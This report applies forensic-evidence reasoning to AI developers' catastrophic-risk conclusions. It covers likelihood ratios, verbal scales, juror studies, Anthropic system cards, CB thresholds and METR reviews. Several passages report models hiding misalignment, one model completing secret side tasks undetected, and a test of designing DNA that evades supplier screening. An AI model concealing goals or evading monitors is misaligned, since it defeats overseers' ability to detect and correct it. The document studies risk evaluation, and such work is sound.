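Courts face a related problem when someone claims that a recording, image or document is AI-made. Detectors exist for all three, but their error rates depend on the material. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text that caught 26 percent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, a likelihood ratio of only about 3. OpenAI withdrew it within six months for low accuracy. That year Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English proficiency exam (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*). On average, the detectors labeled 61 percent of these essays AI-made, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, but an expert would still need error rates for writers like the one in the case.

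Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a team building a free detector for Canadian courts. It combines several leading algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. CityNews Toronto's *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026), a Canadian Press article, reports that both times she tried it in real situations, the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. Two attempts are far too few to give a failure rate, and an inconclusive answer is better than a confident wrong one, but the team found the tool less effective in the real world than it had seemed in the laboratory.

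Grossman blames this partly on what happens to a file before it reaches a judge. A social media site compresses an image and usually strips out its metadata, the record of when and how someone made it. Forwarding the file by email can change it again, and the original may be lost years before the trial. As with DNA mixtures, if a detector was tested on clean files, we know its error rate only for clean files.

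Voting helps less when the algorithms share weaknesses. If five algorithms each make mistakes 10 percent of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong in about 0.9 percent of cases. If all five make those mistakes on the same compressed files, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, and every wrong vote will be unanimous. A court that hears "all five agreed" should ask how often all five have agreed and been wrong on compressed files.

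The base rate of fake recordings matters here too, and nobody knows it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. That count includes genuine recordings that someone disputed and leaves out forgeries that nobody noticed. If 1 in 100 recordings were fake, and a detector caught 90 percent of fakes but wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine recordings, about 15 percent of its alerts would be correct. If a party had good independent reasons to dispute a recording, the same alert would be much more likely to be correct.

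False alarms can help a guilty defendant, who may claim that a genuine video is fake. In October, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reported that the Council had addressed this problem in guidance for judges. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), judges should look at the rest of the evidence and neither accept such a claim merely because deepfakes exist nor dismiss it out of hand. In one Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, the judge accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

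In a case like that, the other evidence can be more useful than a detector. An officer can testify that she wore the camera, and the police can produce the original file and a record of everyone who handled it. Grossman said that even with a working tool, a court will still need somebody who can testify to "why they think what they think".

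## Which words convey the strength of evidence, and what do listeners understand?

An expert can weigh the evidence correctly and still mislead a court through her choice of words, as most of the FBI's hair examiners did. Suppose a mark at a crime scene has a pattern that 1 in 1,000 shoes would leave, and that the suspect's shoe would certainly leave it. An expert could report the match in at least five ways:

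| Form | What the expert tells the court |
|---|---|
| **Categorical conclusion** | "I identified the suspect's shoe as the source of the mark." |
| **Reasonable certainty** | "To a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, the suspect's shoe made the mark." |
| **Random-match probability** | "The chance that a randomly chosen shoe would match is 1 in 1,000." |
| **Numerical likelihood ratio** | "The match is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made the mark than if another shoe did." |
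| **Verbal scale** | "The match strongly supports the proposition that the suspect's shoe made the mark, and not another shoe." |

The primer for lawyers *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) lists a similar variety of terms in footwear reports and warns that ambiguous wording has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

An "identification" is an opinion about which shoe made the mark, so it depends partly on how probable it was, before the examination, that a particular shoe made it. The same is true of "reasonable scientific certainty". That phrase is also undefined, so one expert might use it when 80 percent sure and another when 99.9 percent sure.

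The random-match probability and the likelihood ratio describe only the evidence. They are interchangeable here because the suspect's shoe was certain to match. If a wet floor made his shoe leave a matching mark only half the time, the likelihood ratio would fall to 500, but the random-match probability would still be 1 in 1,000.

### The European scale

Verbal scales attach a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. The table shows the bands of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), as set out in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025). The right-hand column gives an alternative wording that keeps the form of a ratio.

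| Likelihood ratio | Support for one proposition over the other | The findings are ... if the first proposition is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | None for either | about equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | far more probable |
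| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | exceedingly more probable |

The bands are arbitrary. Ratios of 9,900 and 10,100 are almost the same, but the first is labelled "strong" and the second "very strong". Yet the "very strong" band covers a hundredfold range.

ENFSI's 2015 guideline requires the examiner to settle on a likelihood ratio before looking up the matching phrase. An examiner who started with the word "strong" could skip the question of how probable her findings would be if somebody else's shoe had made the mark. Her report must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. The guideline also recommends that she often estimate the probabilities of possible findings before the examination, so that the actual findings don't influence her estimates. If nobody can formulate an alternative proposition, she must tell the reader that she can't assess the value of the evidence.

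The examiner's number may still rest on her own judgment. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average. If an examiner thought that 5 percent of writers had a feature when 25 percent did, she would report a ratio of 20 instead of 4, and would describe the support as "moderate" when it was "weak".

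An examiner could report a range instead of a single figure, such as 50, or a phrase, such as "moderate support". The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of fibers that support one account of events over another by a factor of "between 10 to 100".

### What the Justice Department permits

American fingerprint examiners mostly report categorical conclusions. The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) permits three: source identification, source exclusion and inconclusive. It applies to the department's own examiners, including the FBI's, but not to those in state and local laboratories.

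Examiners may not claim that an identification excludes every other source in the world, that it rests on the uniqueness of a print, or that they are 100 percent certain. They may not call the method infallible, say it has an error rate of zero, or cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of accuracy. They may state a numerical probability only if they have suitable data. The department also forbids the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires it.

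These rules would have prevented many of the claims that discredited earlier testimony, but they still allow the central claim that two prints came from the same source. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, call the department's parallel rules for firearms illogical because an examiner may testify that two marks came from the same source but not that this excludes all other sources. The first claim implies the second, just as a print that came from the suspect's finger cannot have come from anyone else's.

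The department also explains "source identification" in two ways that are not equivalent. It defines the term as the examiner's opinion that the features give "extremely strong support" to a common source, and also as the opinion that the probability of different sources is negligible. Inferring that probability from the strength of support requires prior odds, which the examiner doesn't have.

"Extremely strong" is hard to justify from the studies of examiners' accuracy. On the European scale, it means a likelihood ratio of more than a million. When examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study judged a latent print good enough to identify someone, they reported an identification for 61 percent of same-source pairs and 0.15 percent of different-source pairs. The ratio is about 400, which is "moderately strong" on the same scale. That is an average over prints of varying clarity. The ratio is probably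 higher for an identification from an excellent print, but no study has shown that it reaches a million.

### The 2025 international standard

In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new requirements for all forensic disciplines. Part 4 of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) covers interpretation, whether by a statistical model or by human judgment. Laboratories must have documented methods that suit their purpose, and validation studies should support those methods. An examiner who departs from the method must justify and record the departure.

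Under the main provisions on opinions, which Kotsoglou and Biedermann quote, an examiner who compares two propositions must assess the likelihood ratio. She may form a categorical opinion only if she judges that it would be "impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true", and even then she may not present the opinion as a fact.

The test of impossibility amounts to a likelihood ratio of infinity. That can be reasonable for an exclusion, such as when a clear DNA profile from one person differs from the suspect's. For an identification, the examiner would have to know that no other gun could have left the marks on a bullet, but she has usually compared the bullet with only one gun. Kotsoglou and Biedermann object that she dismisses all the other guns without examining them.

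Read strictly, the test would rule out almost every identification. But the examiner decides whether the evidence meets it, and a sincere examiner can be wrong. The FBI examiners who wrongly matched the Madrid print to Brandon Mayfield might well have thought their observations were impossible if the print was someone else's.

Part 5 of the ISO standard, on reporting, requires reports to be accurate, clear, transparent, complete, unambiguous, impartial and suitable for their intended use. According to Morrison and colleagues, it also recommends showing readers the whole verbal scale, not just the phrase that applies.

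### Why many examiners keep "identification"

*Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) summarizes a NIST workshop at which scientists, examiners and lawyers discussed these choices. The statistician Hal Stern said that categorical conclusions are easy to understand but deal poorly with uncertainty. For many kinds of evidence, examiners lack the data to calculate a likelihood ratio. Participants worried that estimating one from the available data would add more subjectivity, and that neither examiners nor juries knew enough statistics for the method to work in American courts.

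A lack of data gives examiners some reason not to report numbers, but it doesn't justify more confidence. An examiner who can't estimate how often different guns leave similar marks can't know that it never happens.

It is also doubtful that people understand categorical conclusions. Heidi Eldridge, a fingerprint researcher, told the workshop that an examiner who says "100% certain" means that she examined the evidence and is confident in her work. Jurors take the same words to mean that she made no mistake.

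Chemists have a better case, because a laboratory might identify cocaine by combining a color test with infrared spectroscopy and mass spectrometry, which are very unlikely to all be wrong. *Error Terror in Forensic Science*, a 2016 article in *Spectroscopy* by the forensic chemist Glen Jackson, defends phrases such as "effectively zero error" because jurors find likelihood ratios so hard to interpret. ISO's Part 4 also exempts tests that answer the question directly, as long as they are selective and sensitive enough.

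Even so, NIST objected when a drug-testing standard described such a combination of tests as leaving "no uncertainty". Jackson himself points out that a laboratory is far more likely to get a wrong answer from a mislabeled sample than from an error in the chemistry. An accurate spectrometer doesn't protect a defendant whose sample was swapped, so the court needs the error rate of the whole process.

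Several American forensic disciplines are moving toward statements of support. Footwear examiners have drafted a scale that stops at "strong support" for a particular shoe, and document examiners are replacing phrases such as "probably wrote". Some fingerprint examiners want to add "support for same source" and "support for different sources" to their three conclusions, which would let them report evidence that they now have to call inconclusive. Not everyone in the profession backs the change yet.

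### How much weight people give a likelihood ratio

Researchers can test whether people understand a likelihood ratio by asking for their odds before and after they hear it. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the effective likelihood ratio, which is the weight they gave the evidence. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4, hears a ratio of 100 and ends with even odds. Her effective ratio is 4. If she had applied Bayes' rule, she would have ended with odds of 25 to 1.

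Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers with experiments on how people understand numerical likelihood ratios and other formats. People updated too little in nearly all the studies that measured updating. After they heard a ratio of a million, their median effective ratio, the one implied by how much they changed their odds, was often below ten. In a 2021 experiment by Agnes Bali and colleagues, the same participants saw evidence with a ratio of 100 expressed as a likelihood ratio, as a random-match probability and as a phrase about support. The median effective ratio was below ten for all three formats.

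Some of this caution is sensible. If a juror suspects that the laboratory wrongly reports a match 1 percent of the time, she should treat a ratio of a million as about 100. The experiments can also exaggerate how much people undervalue the evidence. Many asked about guilt, which depends on more than who left a trace, and some accepted answers only as percentages from 0 to 100, which discourages answers such as 99.99. But neither explanation seems enough to account for people treating a ratio of a million as less than ten.

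People may distinguish only between "weak" and "strong" evidence. When researchers tested ratios of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000, participants gave similar answers for the lower two and similar answers for the upper three. Morrison and colleagues suspect a threshold between 100 and 450, but nobody has yet tested this properly. If they are right, jurors will miss most of the distinctions in a seven-step scale.

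Explaining likelihood ratios to listeners has helped little. In a 2025 experiment by William Thompson and colleagues, participants watched videos of an expert who gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, and some also heard an explanation of what the ratio meant. Seven of 232 people who heard the explanation updated as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. These counts leave out people who started with even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy would have led them to the same answer. The fallacy appeared to be committed by 13 percent of those who heard the explanation and 17 percent of those who did not.

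Evidence that words prevent the fallacy is inconsistent. Two experiments showed people a fallacious interpretation of the testimony and asked whether it was correct. The table gives the share who accepted it:

| Testimony they had read | Thompson and Newman (2015) | Bali and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical likelihood ratio | 86% | 93% |
| Random-match probability | 78% | 74% |
| Verbal support | 26% | 84% |

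Describing the strength of evidence in words seemed much less likely to mislead people in one experiment, but made little difference in the other. Morrison and colleagues think that many participants simply agreed with sentences that resembled the testimony. When researchers used people's own odds to judge whether they had committed the fallacy, between 2 and 17 percent had.

Professionals do better, but not reliably. In a 1998 study by Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken, participants judged statements from real trials. On average, criminal-justice professionals accepted fallacious statements 15 percent of the time, forensic-science students 32 percent and forensic-medicine students 69 percent. Elmarije van Straalen and colleagues (2020) gave fingerprint reports to 269 Dutch detectives, prosecutors, judges and other professionals, who got about a quarter of the questions wrong and overestimated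 their own understanding.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not show which format is best. None of the 17 papers tested wording that keeps the form of a ratio, such as "much more probable if". An evaluator who adopts the European scale for AI can argue that it is logical, but not that a company board will understand it.

### Weak evidence, read backward

A likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of guilt should make a juror slightly more inclined to convict. Kristy Martire and colleagues found that it can instead make jurors less inclined to convict, which they called the weak-evidence effect. One likely reason is that listeners expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, so they hear "weak support" as an admission that the case is poor.

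A 2014 experiment compared ways of presenting the same evidence. Of the participants who read only a verbal phrase, 64 percent changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. That share was 32 percent among those who saw the whole scale with its numbers, 38 percent among those who saw a mark on a line, and 13 percent among those who saw only a numerical ratio. With numbers, most participants could tell which side the evidence supported, but they still did not update their beliefs correctly.

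The same mistake could be dangerous in an AI evaluation. If evaluators report "limited evidence" that a model helps novices make a virus, executives may feel reassured by a result that should have worried them slightly. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with executives. Evaluators can still guard against the mistake by stating whether the result makes the capability more or less likely, for example, "This result makes a dangerous capability somewhat more likely than we thought before the test."

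### Telling jurors about error

Jurors respond more to information about possible errors than to how an examiner words a match. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013), Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell varied how an examiner described a match, from a simple statement to a claim of near certainty. The wording had little effect on judgments of guilt, but people gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that he could have made an error.

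*Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) tested how stating an error rate affected 897 people who read testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. Stating an error rate for the fingerprint comparison cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds. It produced no such drop for the voice comparison, which participants already trusted less.

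An error rate therefore seems to matter most when people had assumed that a method hardly ever fails, though the experiment does not show that they reduced their trust by the right amount. The experiment also suggests that the Justice Department has regulated the less important part of the testimony, since it bans many overconfident phrases but does not require examiners to state a measured error rate.

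### Scales for climate and intelligence reports

Advisers to governments have used verbal scales for longer. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

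US analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its present form in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set out its scale in 2010 guidance to its authors.

| IPCC phrase | Probability | US intelligence phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
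| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An event with a probability of 60 percent is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" can describe an event with a probability of 99 percent.

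Both scales give the probability that something is true or will happen, whereas the European forensic scale gives the strength of one piece of evidence. Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. A likelihood ratio of 5,000 is "strong" support on the forensic scale, but if the prior odds are 1 to 100,000, the probability is still just under 5 percent, which an intelligence analyst would call "almost no chance".

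### Probability and confidence

A weather service with decades of records and a traveler with a hunch may both put the chance of rain at 30 percent, but the weather service has a much better basis for its estimate. The IPCC and US intelligence agencies therefore report confidence separately from probability.

IPCC authors rate confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Intelligence analysts use low, moderate and high, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. For forensic scientists, the University of Dundee's *Uncertainty in scientific evidence* distinguishes direct uncertainty about an item of evidence from indirect uncertainty about the science used to interpret it. A likelihood ratio suits direct uncertainty, but an expert may only be able to describe indirect uncertainty in a caveat.

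Confidence matters because it indicates how much a probability might change. Suppose evaluators estimate a 5 percent chance that a model gives novices substantial uplift. If that figure comes from several large laboratory trials, another trial will probably not change it much. If it is the average guess of three virologists, one trial could raise it to 40 percent, so a board has more reason to wait for the trial or to add safeguards in the meantime.

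Readers can easily mistake confidence for probability. In January 2025, the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The agency was leaning toward a laboratory origin on thin evidence, but a hurried reader could think it considered that origin improbable. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Anthropic stated "high confidence" that a Chinese state group was responsible for the 2025 spying campaign, but gave no probability.

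Defining probability phrases does not ensure that readers use the definitions. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's scale in 24 countries and 17 languages. People across these countries took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions and made them more consistent across languages.

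Probability phrases need their numerical ranges in the same sentence. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the intelligence phrases on 924 people. Readers' interpretations agreed with the official ranges 32 percent of the time when they saw no numbers, and 66 percent of the time when the range followed each phrase in brackets. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the phrase, brought no substantial improvement. An evaluator who defines "unlikely" only in an appendix should expect most readers to supply their own meaning. Even with the range in the text, about a third of interpretations will probably not match it.

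## What do developers' risk conclusions claim, and how much doubt should trigger action?

In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. According to gentic.news, it turned on stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI took similar precautions that July with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A forensic examiner would have called both results inconclusive, but the companies acted on them as if they were positive.

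Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has dangerous capabilities and more on assessing the overall level of risk. A verdict on overall risk is harder to check because it depends on what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how many people would try to misuse it. Verdicts on separate thresholds are still issued as well.

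### Four conclusions about one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, draws four main conclusions about catastrophic risk:

| Danger | What would count as crossing the threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | Treated as crossed |
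| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists | Not crossed |
| Automated research | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or the model can replace the company's researchers | Not crossed |
| Misaligned behavior | No threshold, only a level of risk | "Low rather than very low" |

Anthropic states its CB-1 conclusion at three different strengths. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic later writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold" and that it has treated recent models as having crossed it to be on the safe side. After describing the test results, it concludes only that the model "may" cross. A busy executive will read the strongest claim, which does no harm here because it is also the most cautious. For CB-2, the stronger claim is in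 the detailed section, where Anthropic states that it has "determined" that the model does not cross the threshold, while in the summary it acknowledges "some uncertainty".

Some tests have a threshold set in advance. Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

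In a third test, the model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but evade DNA suppliers' screening. The model met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Even Anthropic's lowest alarm level, "low concern", requires success with all ten. Anthropic doubts that the grading reflects what would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test.

### The case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2

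For its CB-2 verdict, Anthropic relied mainly on experts in chemical and biological defense. They tried to plan an attack with the model's help, then rated how much it had added, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

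That record is weaker than it sounds because the panel was small. If nine experts had rated a model and none had given it a 4, the upper 95 percent bound on the share of similar experts who would give it a 4 would still be 28 percent. The chemists' disagreement also suggests that the rating depends heavily on who asks the questions, or on which attack they try to plan.

If anything, the results of one planning exercise suggested danger. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease experts scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Of the nine participants who gave an opinion, seven thought the task impossible without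 the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agree that the non-experts had largely closed the gap. But every team had the model, and nobody compared their plans with the unaided work of a world-leading specialist, which is the comparison relevant to the CB-2 definition.

The kinds of mistakes the model made are the best argument for Anthropic's verdict. It gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew the field caught these errors and others carried them forward, so the model still needed an expert to check it and had not replaced one. But Anthropic acknowledges that these faults may be more pronounced in the version it used for the exercises, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests.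 The weaknesses that support the verdict could therefore come partly from using that version.

Independent reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that so much depended on so few experts. They also questioned an automated test of the model's ability to design RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. If the model's score was still rising when its budget ran out, the test understated its ability. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess for other risks, but reported no such assessment for the risk that CB-2 covers.

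Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion. A test has a likelihood ratio of 1 if no result could have changed the conclusion.

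### Why a rule-out claim needs a false negative rate

An evaluator who rules out a capability claims that the model did too badly to have it. This is like a fingerprint examiner excluding a suspect because two prints differ too much to have come from one finger. But a poor prompt can make a capable model fail, just as a smudge can make two prints from one finger look different.

So neither claim means much until someone has measured how often the test misses what it is meant to detect. If a test misses 10 percent of dangerous models, a negative result is at most ten times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, even if the test never raises a false alarm. Examiners in the 2025 fingerprint study reported exclusions about 17 times as often for prints from different people as for prints from the same person. No developer can give a comparable figure for a rule-out claim about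 weapons, because developers lack reference models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) was franker than most. It described the CB-2 verdict as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers could tell from this which way the evidence was moving, but not whether Anthropic thought the chance of being wrong was 5 percent or 40 percent.

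### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation that this phrase means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. "Significant" is also vague, since it could mean a risk of at least 1 in 100 or at least 1 in 100,000.

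Without numbers attached, the labels were hard for even Anthropic to use consistently. The Mythos 5 system card called the risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary 16 days after publication. In July, Anthropic assessed the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" too. In August, it deliberately changed its assessment to "low", and it kept that label for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

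Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after that summer's cybersecurity incidents. More doubt about a small risk can properly raise the estimate, though this may look like the confusion of confidence with probability that intelligence analysts try to avoid. Suppose evaluators had put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, but now think the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, fifty times the old estimate. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's wording whether its change was that large or a tenth of that size.

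Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that made the change, makes graded claims, including that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is "very unlikely". It also makes four supporting claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How well these weaker claims support the stronger one depends on whether they rest on separate evidence. Suppose each supporting claim has a likelihood ratio of 3 against hidden misalignment. Starting from even odds, four independent claims would bring the probability down to about 1 percent. If all four relied on the same evidence, it would be 25 percent.

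Good behavior by earlier models and good results in alignment tests are overlapping evidence, because both count for much less if models can hide what they are doing. Anthropic argues separately that models are "unlikely" to be very good at hiding it, and lists the possibility that this is wrong among the report's limitations. Three weeks later, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected.

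METR reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers would never hear of a review that a company blocked.

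Some corrections narrow the scope of a claim. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April. Three days later, it clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. It also narrowed a passage about future alignment risks to cover only failures like those it had seen in that model. The original wording had claimed more than the tests supported, and readers can see by how much in the public changelog.

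### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Only the conclusion about automated research uses a numerical threshold. Under Anthropic's July policy, as summarized by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses that threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

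In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

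METR was right about that. An estimate of 1.97 shows that the true figure is below 2 only if the margin of error is very small, and Anthropic's private wording shows that it wasn't. The public sentence was technically consistent with the estimate but left out the uncertainty.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The evaluators saw far more evidence for METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of it had several plausible readings, and Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid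 helping rival developers. Readers therefore have little with which to check METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz gives the estimate as about 1.9, and possibly as high as 3.

Anthropic then wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' study, thinks the company already has. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it still did not treat the threshold as met. Mowshowitz objects to that decision more strongly than to any other in the system card.

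Part of the dispute comes from wording. In September Anthropic ruled out a threshold crossing because it did "not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". As Cotra summarizes the policy, the test is whether the company observes *or expects* a doubling and whether AI is a *plausible* cause. A company could truthfully say it had not observed such an acceleration and still meet the policy's test.

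The September system card also cites METR's testing as consistent with the card's conclusion. METR (2026) explains that this assessment relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. An assessment like this can catch bad reasoning, but it would probably miss errors in the scores.

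### How probable must danger be before a company acts?

None of these verdicts settles what to do. A board can raise a false alarm by acting against a danger that isn't there, or miss a real one by failing to act. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the board should act when:

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranged, this gives the lowest probability that justifies action:

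*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the board should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 percent.

| A miss costs ... as much as a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The first row is the criminal trial. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if it thinks guilt is more than 91 percent likely. Courts don't define proof beyond reasonable doubt by a number, but the same principle applies. A jury that thought a defendant 50 percent likely to be guilty would have to acquit because guilt was not proven. But failing to prove that a model is dangerous is not a reason to release it. With the stakes in the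 fourth row, a board that thought a model 50 percent likely to help terrorists would be at fifty times its limit.

The rule also shows how good a test must be to support a rule-out claim. Suppose a board acts above 1 percent and the test never raises a false alarm. The last column gives the number of known dangerous models the test would have to catch, without a miss, to show with 95 percent confidence that its false negative rate is low enough.

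| Probability of danger before the test | Highest acceptable false negative rate | Dangerous models to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 296 |
| 10% | 9% | 32 |
| 2% | 49% | 5 |

An evaluation as reliable as a fingerprint exclusion would lower a board's estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 6 percent, which is still too high. Most of the reassurance in a rule-out claim therefore has to come from what the board believed before the evaluation. A low starting probability was easier to justify when models were plainly too weak to help anyone. Now that Anthropic calls its own verdict "much less clear", that probability needs separate evidence. Similarity to the previous model isn't enough if nobody measured whether that model was safe.

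Frequent releases raise the chance of at least one miss. Anthropic released at least five models between June and November 2026. If each of five models had an independent 1 percent chance of being a miss, the combined chance would be about 5 percent.

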